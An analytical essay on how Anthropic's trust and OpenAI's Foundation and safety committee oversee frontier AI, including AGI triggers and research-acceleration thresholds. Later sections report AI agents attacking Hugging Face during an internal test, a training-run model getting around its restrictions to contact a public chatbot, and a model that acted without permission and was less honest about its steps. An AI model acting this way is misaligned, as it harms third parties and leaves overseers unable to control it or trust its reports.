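Giving the votes to people who have pledged their wealth away is quite clever, because they have less reason to weaken the trust for money. It is less appealing that employees lose their Class E stock if they go to work for a rival, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. An engineer who left over safety and joined a competing laboratory would lose any vote on the trust's future, while employees who stayed, and who are likely to think better of the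 management, would keep theirs.

Outside investors have less power against the trust than they did before the listing, when they could contribute to a supermajority against it. Together they now have less than half of the general vote, so they couldn't reach any supermajority of that vote without the founders. Google and Amazon, two of the company's most important backers, have Class N stock and generally can't vote. If the main worry is that big technology companies will get rid of the trust to speed up their returns, the new structure is an improvement.

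But it shifts the power to override the trust towards the company's management. Two of the seven founders are the chief executive and the president, and both sit on the board that the trustees are supposed to hold to its mission. Rijo also found two irrevocable proxies that let Dario Amodei vote the shares of two charities. The trustees are most likely to need their full power in a serious dispute with the founders, when the founders would also have the strongest reason to try to bypass them.

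The founders would still need to agree among themselves and persuade the employees, and the fight would be very public. They also chose to create the trust when no law required it. The new structure will reassure anyone who thinks the founders are the people most likely to protect the mission. The prospectus expresses this view, calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" (The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*). But if the founders are always the most likely to protect the mission, it isn't obvious why the company needs a trust.

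### What the public can now read

On 7 October 2026 the trust agreement was still private, and loops noted that the trust had no duty to publish it. Nineteen days later Anthropic filed its prospectus with 33 exhibits, including the company's charter, its bylaws and an investors' rights agreement. Exhibits 99.1 and 99.2 are the trust and founder agreements, according to Rijo. For three years outsiders had judged the trust mostly from summaries by the company and its lawyers. They can now check those summaries against the agreement, including its rules for overriding the trustees.

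Anthropic blacked out large parts of the commercial contracts in its filing, including the price of computer chips and the revenue targets attached to funding from Google. Such redactions are normal, but they limit how well outsiders can judge the trust. Google can make $30 billion of funding depend on Anthropic's revenue. If the trust's directors wanted to delay an important model for six months, the delay might cost Anthropic a few weeks' sales or a large part of that money. The directors can find out which, and the trustees can ask, but the redactions keep the public from knowing.

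Much less is known about what the trustees do. Their names and the names of the directors they elect are public, but their votes, their advice to the company's leaders, and any warnings the company has ignored are not. It is also not publicly known whether Anthropic has ever refused them information.

The trustees have one regular chance to address the public. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company promises will be the first in an annual series, ends with two pages of commentary from the trust. The rest is the company's assessment of its own progress, with a foreword by Daniela Amodei. The trust could use its commentary to criticise Anthropic, though Anthropic publishes the report.

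### Would the trust use its power?

In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, worried investors and clients asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen at Anthropic. He said it couldn't (TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*). OpenAI's directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, whereas Anthropic's must take stockholders' financial interests into account.

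Israel was answering people who feared that an oversight body would be too strong. His answer does not reassure the many critics of the trust who fear that it is too weak, because if investors can be sure that the trust will never cause a sudden crisis, a reckless chief executive can be fairly sure of it too.

The crisis at OpenAI is also a warning about employees, because staff with valuable equity helped force Altman's return. Anthropic's investors now have less formal power than OpenAI's critics might have feared, but if thezvi is right, its founders and staff have a legal route to the same result and wouldn't need to threaten to resign.

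The trust's defenders could reply that it works mainly through appointments. If the trustees choose independent and careful directors, they may never have to remove one. Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan have all held senior positions elsewhere and don't need Anthropic to make their careers, so they may be willing to disagree with a chief executive.

This is a reasonable defence, and it makes the choice of people very important. thezvi thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", and the appointments support him. The four trustees known to be serving in October 2026 come from global health, central banking, national security and physics. The trust's three directors come from entertainment, government and pharmaceuticals. All are impressive people, but none is known mainly for AI safety research.

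A trustee who can't tell a good safety test from a bad one has to rely on someone who can, and many people with that expertise work for Anthropic. This might not matter much, since Bernanke has deep experience of running an institution through a crisis, and Narasimhan's industry has to prove that its products are safe before it can sell them. The trustees can also ask the company for resources, and outside evaluators now work inside Anthropic. Still, the trustees could easily reduce the problem by appointing one or two independent safety researchers, which they already have the power to do.

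Financial pressure will also test the trust. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the listing to put increasing pressure on the company's governance. Anthropic has warned its new stockholders that it may make decisions that conflict with their "short, medium or long-term financial interests", which should make it harder for them to claim they weren't told. But they can still sell their shares, and a falling price hurts every employee who owns stock. The founders' stakes were worth nearly $150 billion in total at the offering price. They have pledged to give 80% of their equity to charity, which would leave each of them with stock worth about $4 billion.

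The trust's position could strengthen over time. The Class F share will eventually expire as founders leave, and so will the employees' Class E stock. If the Class T share is still in place, the trust will keep its majority of the board, with no founders' bloc to oppose it. thezvi expects this to happen well after the date by which Anthropic expects AI to have transformed the world. If so, the trust would be most powerful only after the decisions it was designed for.

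## How much power does OpenAI's safety committee have, and what does it reveal?

As far as outsiders know, Anthropic's trustees have never used their power against the company's leaders. OpenAI's board did so in November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, but he returned within a week. The board created its Safety and Security Committee six months later.

### Five days in November

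In 2023 a nonprofit controlled all of OpenAI, including the for-profit company that sold ChatGPT. Investors had no vote on the nonprofit's board, so a majority of its six directors could dismiss the chief executive without anyone else's approval. On 17 November four of them dismissed Sam Altman. The four were the researcher Ilya Sutskever, the technology executive Adam D'Angelo, and two other outside directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. The remaining two directors were Altman himself and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

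The board said publicly that Altman "was not consistently candid" with it and that it had lost confidence in him, but it gave no examples. Staff asked for specific facts and got nothing in writing, although Sutskever later testified that he had already sent the outside directors a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct.

Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and to anyone who wanted to follow him. Within days more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, had signed a letter threatening to accept. Investors wanted Altman back. Many employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at around $86 billion, and the deal looked unlikely to go through without him. Late on 21 November OpenAI announced his return. Of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board.

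The old board seems to have acted lawfully. The new directors hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to the summary OpenAI released in March 2024, the firm concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, though Altman's conduct hadn't required his removal. OpenAI didn't publish the full report. The old directors had the power to choose who ran the company, but they lost because they couldn't make its staff stay. Nearly all the staff had somewhere else to go, and Microsoft already had a licence to the technology.

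A fuller explanation would probably have helped the directors. Employees who don't know why their boss has gone have little reason to put the board's judgement ahead of their own savings. But Sutskever knew the reasons better than almost anyone and still changed his mind, so an explanation might well not have been enough.

In video testimony for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, McCauley said the directors also "did not have a high degree of confidence that we were informed", according to Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud*. This worried her more because she expected the stakes to get much higher. Musk's side argued that Altman's quick return had weakened the board further.

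### What the Foundation controls

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's control and turn the nonprofit into a separate charity working on health care, education and science. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, pressed the company to change the plan. In October 2025 they allowed a different restructuring, on conditions that both offices can enforce. The California Attorney General set out the conditions in a memorandum with OpenAI, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists very similar ones.

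The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, chooses the company's directors. It must also give written approval before the company changes its mission, sells major assets or issues new shares that carry a vote on directors. The Foundation can remove directors, but so can two-thirds of the shareholders, for up to a third of the board in any twelve months, according to *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a group critical of the change.

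The Foundation owned about 26% of the company at the time. If its shares count in a vote to remove a director, then without its support, holders of about 90% of the other shares would have to vote for removal to reach two-thirds. The Foundation would then choose the replacement. Investors could remove one stubborn director as a warning to the others, but they would find it very hard to take over the board this way.

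The Foundation did lose one important power, its special right to govern AGI. OpenAI had previously reserved AGI for the nonprofit, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, so the nonprofit could have decided not to sell it at all. This was OpenAI's closest equivalent to the power that DeepMind's Ethics Board reportedly held. The Foundation now has to rely on its power over directors and its say in safety decisions.

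That authority is unusually strong on paper. OpenAI's directors usually balance profit against public benefit, but under the agreements, they must consider "only the Mission" on safety and security issues and may not weigh stockholders' financial interests.

The mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and a director could use that to justify almost any decision. A director could sincerely believe that releasing a model early brings its benefits sooner, pays for safety research, and may keep a less careful competitor from taking the lead. All of these reasons favour the release that shareholders want. The rule should keep the company's revenue out of the discussion, but it would be very hard to prove that revenue had influenced anyone's vote.

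It's also unclear which decisions the rule covers. The agreements don't list lobbying among the safety and security issues, for example, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether the committee reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon.

### Release, training and internal use

The memorandum gives the Safety and Security Committee oversight of OpenAI's safety and security practices "with respect to model development and deployment". The committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when a model is below the risk level at which OpenAI's policy would block it.

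"Development" surely includes training, so the committee can review how OpenAI trains its models. Its power to stop a training run is much less clear. "Up to and including" normally introduces the most drastic item on a list, which here is halting a release. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that stopping a training run is more drastic, and that the committee therefore can't order it.

A lawyer for the committee could reply that a pause in training counts as a safety measure. Another clause probably gives them a better argument, because it promises the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security. If the committee has to approve the security of a training run, it can presumably refuse.

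Internal use raises a similar problem. If OpenAI's engineers use a new model to write code, the company has arguably deployed it but hasn't released it in the ordinary sense.

| Stage | Can the committee review it? | Can the committee stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Yes, as "development" | Not stated, but the approval right may allow it |
| Use inside OpenAI | Probably, as "deployment" | Not stated, and depends partly on what "release" means |
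| Public release | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI has not published the two documents that could settle how much power the committee has. One is the board's written consent of 15 September 2024, which sets out the committee's authority. The other is the contract between the Foundation and the company, which creates the approval right. OpenAI had to give California's attorney general a copy of the contract, so at least one party outside OpenAI should know its terms.

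OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* clearly applies to training, but it leaves decisions about safeguards to executives. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and the safety committee "provides oversight of these decisions". A model that reaches Critical, the highest level of danger, needs safeguards during development even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

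In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that, during an internal cybersecurity test, about 700 AI agents had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents stole internal credentials and copied private code. A power to halt releases wouldn't have prevented this, because the attack happened at the stage before release.

Not For Private Gain (2026) lists several points at which somebody at OpenAI could have stopped the test. Staff linked suspicious activity to it on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations. The company then took about a week to realise that its models were behind the attack. It isn't publicly known whether the committee heard about the earlier warnings. OpenAI (2026) said the committee would oversee the review of the incident,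 which is a sensible role but one that begins after the damage has happened.

The agreements address part of McCauley's complaint about information. The committee's chair can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and must receive any safety information that the company's directors receive. This is much better access than the 2023 directors seem to have had. But the directors can share only what they know, and in July the company's own managers were slow to understand what had happened.

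### Two boards with mostly the same people

The Foundation supervises the company through a board made up largely of the company's own directors. When the restructuring took effect, the only Foundation director who didn't also sit on the company's board was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the safety committee. Most of the Foundation's directors are therefore checking decisions they helped make as company directors. The agreements require annual training on their separate duties. That may help an honest director notice a conflict, but it doesn't add anyone to the Foundation's board who might disagree with the company.

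According to the OpenAI Foundation, two more people joined both boards in July 2026: David Vélez, who runs the Latin American bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the financial company BNY. Both companies are important enough customers that OpenAI profiles them on its website. Not For Private Gain describes a possible conflict of interest, though it could make the two directors less cautious or more so. A bank wants better models, but it also has a lot to lose from a model that breaks into computer systems.

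Altman is the only member of management on the company's board, so most directors are independent in the narrow sense that they are not part of management. The agreements require an independent majority, but let the board decide whether a director's other interests compromise their judgement.

The Foundation also has a financial interest. It owns shares in the company and will receive more if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the committee towards releasing models quickly. The money would go to a charity, so no director would get rich from it, but a director might still be influenced by the thought of the diseases it could help to cure.

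The agreements gave OpenAI a year, until late October 2026, to have a second Foundation director who didn't sit on the company's board. In early September it still hadn't named one. Paul Christiano announced on 9 September that he was joining. He had led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust. He became a director of the Foundation and a member of the safety committee. He is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, according to the OpenAI Foundation.

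Christiano's appointment appears to meet the requirement about seven weeks early. Delaware asked for two Foundation directors, including Kolter, who don't serve on the company's board, and there are now two. California's version refers to "at least one current NFP director", meaning a director of the nonprofit. If "current" means someone who was already a director in October 2025, Christiano doesn't count, and one of the others would have to leave the company's board. But that reading would make the two states' conditions differ for no obvious reason, so it is probably wrong. When the Foundation announced the appointment, it mentioned its commitments to the attorneys general but didn't say whether it considered this one met.

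Christiano is also a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests advanced models. In that job he will recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations, so the government can't use one of its most experienced people to evaluate any company's models. The recusal doesn't keep him out of any of the committee's decisions.

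Christiano is unusually worried about AI for a member of a company's safety committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated a 4% risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI within a year and 15% within three years. He didn't think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, and he wrote that his joining the board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

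The committee had four members in November 2025. If nobody has left, Christiano is the fifth, and three of the five also sit on the company's board. The other two, Christiano and Kolter, would need to persuade one of those three to win a majority vote.

### What the committee has disclosed

OpenAI has named the committee's members from the start. OpenAI (2024) announced the committee in May as a group of four directors, including Altman, and said it would make recommendations to the full board within 90 days. The retired general Paul Nakasone joined in June, and Kolter later that summer. Altman left in September, as Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*. His departure removed the committee's most glaring problem, which was that the chief executive was helping to oversee his own work.

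Information about the committee's decisions has been much harder to find. In November 2025 Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee could request delays to a release until the company met certain conditions. He declined to say whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential (O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel may have one of the most*).

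Kolter answered the question six months later, when he testified in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. He said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that its questions and requests for data had caused delays on many other occasions. He also said the company hadn't pushed back.

This is fairly good evidence that the committee does real work. But in his answer Kolter did not name the models or say how long the delays lasted, and holding up a flagship for two months would show much more power than holding up a minor product for two days. The lack of resistance could mean that OpenAI's executives respect the committee, or that the committee has not yet asked for anything they badly wanted to refuse.

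The testimony also weakens the case for the earlier secrecy. People can infer almost nothing about who argued for what from the number of delays. Kolter gave the number in court and no obvious harm followed, so he could probably have given it to a reporter six months earlier.

The agreements require OpenAI to publish a report on its mission at least once a year, which gives it a regular opportunity to disclose more. By early September 2026 it hadn't published the first one. Not For Private Gain wants the report to explain when the committee has used its powers, what the company told it before the Hugging Face attack, and how much staff time the committee gets.

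### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI slowed its own work twice in the summer and autumn of 2026. After the Hugging Face attack, it paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 1 September the company announced that Astra, its next top model, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI explained these decisions at length in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026), but did not mention the committee in either.

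The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an internal research model got around its restrictions during training and contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI had designed the run to work without internet access. The company's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the run stopped about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI then paused training and evaluations of its most powerful models, along with any other work in which those models used tools.

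On 28 September the company also put off GPT-6.1 Astra, an update due for release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", the Associated Press (2026) reported. It was more persistent than its predecessor, but it sometimes went ahead without permission. It was also less honest about which steps it had taken, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026). OpenAI said this wasn't the model that had contacted the chatbot, so the delay and the pause seem to have had separate causes.

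The committee's role in either decision is unknown. It may have demanded the delay or heard about it afterwards from Jain's team. Jain, an employee and not a director, gave the public explanation, and the news reports don't mention the committee.

This silence is only weak evidence that the committee stayed out of the decision. The two delays that Kolter described in May became public because he had to testify about them, and OpenAI might not have disclosed a third either. Still, the company had a good reason to credit the committee if it could. That same week, Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop OpenAI from developing new products without safety standards approved by a third party, and an order from a committee with an independent chair would have helped the company respond. It therefore seems a bit more likely that the executives made the decision and the committee went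 along with it.

A committee of part-time directors couldn't have stopped the run on 20 September, because it would have needed to meet within minutes. It can, however, set rules in advance and check whether staff follow them. Under the monitoring rules that OpenAI described in August, staff who get a highest-priority alert should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. If the September alert had the highest priority, staff took much longer than the rule allows, and the committee could usefully ask them why.

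The committee could also decide when training resumes, since a restart can wait for a meeting. OpenAI said training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", but didn't specify whether "we" included the committee. The company has also outlined safety cases for training, which would document a new model's risks. These safety cases would let senior management veto certain actions, according to RTVI's *Требования безопасности вынудили OpenAI отложить выпуск новой версии ИИ*, a Russian summary of a Bloomberg report. The summary is loosely worded, but a management veto wouldn't settle whether the committee could overrule a decision to continue.

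### Is the committee strong enough?

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, thought the agreements gave safety and security the "primacy" they needed, and called the committee a critical decision-maker. But Kolter told the Associated Press that the agreements largely confirmed the powers his committee already had. Keeping those powers was still an achievement, because OpenAI's first proposal would have left the nonprofit with no control over the company.

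Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode and one of OpenAI's sharpest critics, said in November 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic". He considered Kolter a good choice, especially if the committee could hire staff. He said the commitments could be "a really big deal" or only words on paper.

Ten months later Calvin signed Not For Private Gain's much gloomier assessment. The group accepted that the committee had used its power to delay releases. But it rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions, mainly because of the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. The rating doesn't quite follow from those incidents. The attack is good evidence that OpenAI's security was poor, but people can make bad security decisions without thinking about shareholders.

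The group's complaint about staff is stronger. It found no public sign that the Foundation had hired anyone to help oversee the company, although the Foundation had hired people to give away money. The Foundation also had no chief executive. OpenAI may have assigned employees to help the committee without announcing it. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety research, so he may not have meant to play down the Foundation's oversight role.

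Five directors with other jobs can't read every test result, so they depend on staff to tell them what is going wrong, and some of those staff have left. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she left at the end of 2024 after the company disbanded two of its safety teams. Some former employees, including three dismissed safety researchers, see the committee as a place to take their concerns. The three addressed it in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni).

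The Foundation doesn't need the company's permission to fix the shortage. Under the memorandum, the company must provide, free of charge, the staff, technology and research access that the Foundation reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The committee could therefore have its own team of investigators fairly soon if the Foundation's directors wanted one, but most of those directors also sit on the company's board, and the company would have to pay for the team.

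## Who decides that advanced AI has arrived and the board's powers apply?

A majority of OpenAI's safety committee could halt a release now, but DeepMind's Ethics Board, if Hodson's source was right, had to wait for AGI, "whenever it may be created". Whoever decided that AGI had arrived would therefore hold a large part of the board's power.

Companies still like triggers because they make promises much easier to make. Google lost nothing in 2014 by agreeing that a panel would control a technology nobody had built, and it could use everything else DeepMind made in the meantime. A trigger also keeps a board meant for emergencies from interfering with ordinary products.

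| What starts the power | Example | Who makes the finding | Who can contest it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named event | DeepMind's Ethics Board and AGI | Not published | Not published |
| A named event | OpenAI's AGI clause with Microsoft | OpenAI, with an expert panel to check it from October 2025 | Microsoft, and later the panel |
| A measured threshold | Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research | Anthropic | Outside evaluators, who can disagree but not overrule |
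| Nothing, since the power always applies | Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's safety committee | Nobody | There is no finding to contest |

### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to license some "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, but Microsoft's commercial rights would not extend to AGI itself. OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had built AGI, which OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The software developer Simon Willison traced the later history of this AGI clause through the companies' announcements (Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*).

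TechRadar's *Microsoft says once AGI is declared by OpenAI it will be verified* describes the original clause as a rather vague one that only OpenAI could trigger. OpenAI had a reason to declare AGI early, because doing so would cut off Microsoft's rights. Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board, so it would probably have had to go to court to challenge a declaration.

In 2023 the two companies agreed on a more concrete definition. According to documents The Information reported on in December 2024, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Lawyers can work with a sum of money far more easily than with "most economically valuable work". But profit is a very poor measure of danger. Under this definition, a system that could design a pandemic virus but had no customers would not count as AGI,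 while a good enough advertising system might.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an expert panel would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI (Microsoft, 2025). Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030, or earlier if the panel verified AGI. OpenAI's revenue-share payments would also continue until verification, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. Microsoft could now pursue AGI on its own, but it had to stay within a limit on computing power if it used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before a declaration.

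The panel protected Microsoft from a premature declaration but not from a late one, because it had nothing to review until OpenAI made one. This was a small gap in a commercial contract, since OpenAI would benefit from declaring. It would be the main problem in a safety agreement, because declaring would let somebody else stop the company's work.

The companies named no panel members in their October announcement, and there is no public sign that they ever did. In February 2026 they said that the definition of AGI and the process for recognising it hadn't changed. Two months later they announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) both took this to mean that the clause was dead. They are probably right, but the contract is unpublished, and the terms Willison quotes don't cover the research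 rights that were to end with the panel's finding. Part of the old process could therefore survive for those rights.

Less than five months after the April deal, OpenAI president Greg Brockman said of the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Under the old clause, the exact meaning of his remark would have mattered legally to Microsoft.

### Is GPT-6 Astra AGI?

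Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, went further than Brockman and said that AGI had arrived. Neither man gave a definition or a test. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared Astra with the many tests that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game, and concluded that none is generally accepted.

If a contract gave a board control of AGI and three arbitrators had to decide whether Astra qualified, they might start with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable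 answers. Astra's time horizon may be shorter.

The models did much worse on work that needs judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The first arbitrator uses a common description of AGI. The Indian Express' *What does AGI mean for OpenAI now?* describes it as systems that can perform "a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level". Astra probably meets this description. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In ARC-AGI-3, a test of working out the rules of unfamiliar environments, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It can also do software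 tasks that take a person several days. Together these look like a wide enough range, and the description doesn't require that range to include philosophy.

The second arbitrator uses the definition in OpenAI's Charter, which requires a system to outperform people at most "economically valuable work", and Astra probably fails. A model with a 27-hour horizon still fails half the time on tasks of that length, and most paid work doesn't come with an automatic check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of its own two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, and 35% of those lasting four to eight hours. If AI agents can't complete most of these tasks at the company that builds them, it is hard to argue that they outperform people at most work elsewhere. The arbitrator would also have to decide whether "economically valuable work"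 includes physical work such as plumbing.

The third arbitrator uses the $100 billion test, finds METR's measurements almost useless, and needs a forecast of OpenAI's profits instead. Even a forecast might not be enough to decide, because the reported wording refers to the systems' ability to generate the money, so OpenAI might not have to earn it first.

The arbitrators have the same evidence but reach a different answer under each of the three definitions. The answer is probably yes under one and probably no under another, and under the third it depends on financial figures. All three definitions have circulated publicly, and two came from OpenAI. Whoever chose the definition when the parties signed would have had more influence over the result than anyone who later tested the model.

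### Anthropic applies its own threshold

A measured threshold avoids arguments about the word AGI. Anthropic's main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has one for AI that speeds up AI research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains two ways to meet it. The first is to build a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two would have before. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

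In August 2026 Anthropic reported a less than twofold speed-up. METR saw the unredacted report and calculated from its figures that the speed-up was 1.97-fold. METR thought Anthropic could plausibly have crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

Anthropic then changed its prospectus twice. In the version of 26 October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The day before, it had published a document on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, saying that the model probably hadn't met the threshold. Zinner points out that both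 findings can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is going.

Acting on an expectation was sensible. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) shows why with some rough arithmetic. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but wasn't involved in its study of Anthropic. Models improve through more computing power and better algorithms. If computing power grows at its old rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the researchers' work has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. The easy ideas also run out sooner, so Cotra's final guess is about ten times. The inputs are very uncertain, but on this model a company that waits to observe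 a doubling has already automated much of its research.

Outsiders can't check a developer's expectations. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data, but according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR couldn't share Anthropic's forecasts of how future models would score. The prospectus doesn't specify which future models Anthropic meant, or how much acceleration it expected from them.

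Few people will object to that here, because Anthropic's finding went against its apparent interest. But another company with the same rule could say it expected no doubling, and no outsider could show that it was wrong.

Anthropic's finding also requires fairly little of the company. It plans to record all critical AI development, watch for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems, and do more research on security and alignment. It doesn't have to stop anything or hand control to the trust. The policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it can't commit to them on its own. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says the policy established veto points on big advances for senior executives, the board and the trust. But Anthropic can rewrite the policy at any time, so any veto the trustees have under it is much weaker than their right to elect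 directors.

### The incentive to wait

A company's willingness to find that advanced AI has arrived probably depends on the consequences for the company. OpenAI would have gained commercially from declaring AGI to Microsoft. For Anthropic, the consequence was having to publish some plans and reports. A developer that would lose control of its best model has a very strong reason to delay the finding by asking for another month of tests, and it could usually find a respectable scientific reason for them.

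The rules for uncertain evidence therefore matter as much as the threshold. METR's best estimate was that Anthropic's progress had doubled, but Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Suppose a board's powers begin at a doubling, and the uncertainty range stays proportional to the estimate. If someone has to show that the company has crossed the line, the powers begin only when the whole range is above 2, which requires a best estimate of about 3.1. If the company has to show that it hasn't crossed the line, the powers begin at a best estimate of about 1.3. METR's October estimate would have triggered the board's powers under the second rule but not the first.

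A board worried about catastrophe should prefer the second rule and accept that it will sometimes start work early. A false alarm would lead only to a few unnecessary meetings, provided the board doesn't have to halt anything just because its powers have taken effect.

Drafters also have to specify the test procedure. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the organisers' standard software, and 99.9% with software that let it keep its reasoning from one step to the next. Whether it met a threshold of 80% would have depended on which software the company used.

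### Progress without a single moment of arrival

Triggers work best when tied to an event with a clear date, but AI mostly improves by degrees, and unevenly. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks miss some of this unevenness because they tend to use tidy tasks that a computer can mark. If he is right, a trigger based on benchmarks could begin a board's powers too early. But a trigger that requires reliable performance at every kind of work could take effect years after an AI had become dangerous at one of them.

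Several smaller steps would suit gradual progress better than one large one. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Each laboratory would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Sam Altman and Brockman also want laboratories to agree on limits and put safeguards in place before each step up, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

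Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea and published his company's own figures in reply (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). He likes loss as a research tool but thinks it has drawbacks as a limit. Loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could presumably stay within the limit and still make its model far more capable in that stage. Each laboratory would also be measuring its own models, so somebody outside would still have to check the numbers.

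### Models that never leave the company

Many safety rules apply when a company releases a model. Release is a useful trigger because nobody can hide it, but a company that builds a very powerful model may prefer to keep it to itself. On 24 November, Axios published Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, which cited more than two dozen sources and reported that the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. According to Daily Sabah's summary of the report, *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Some wanted training to stop altogether.

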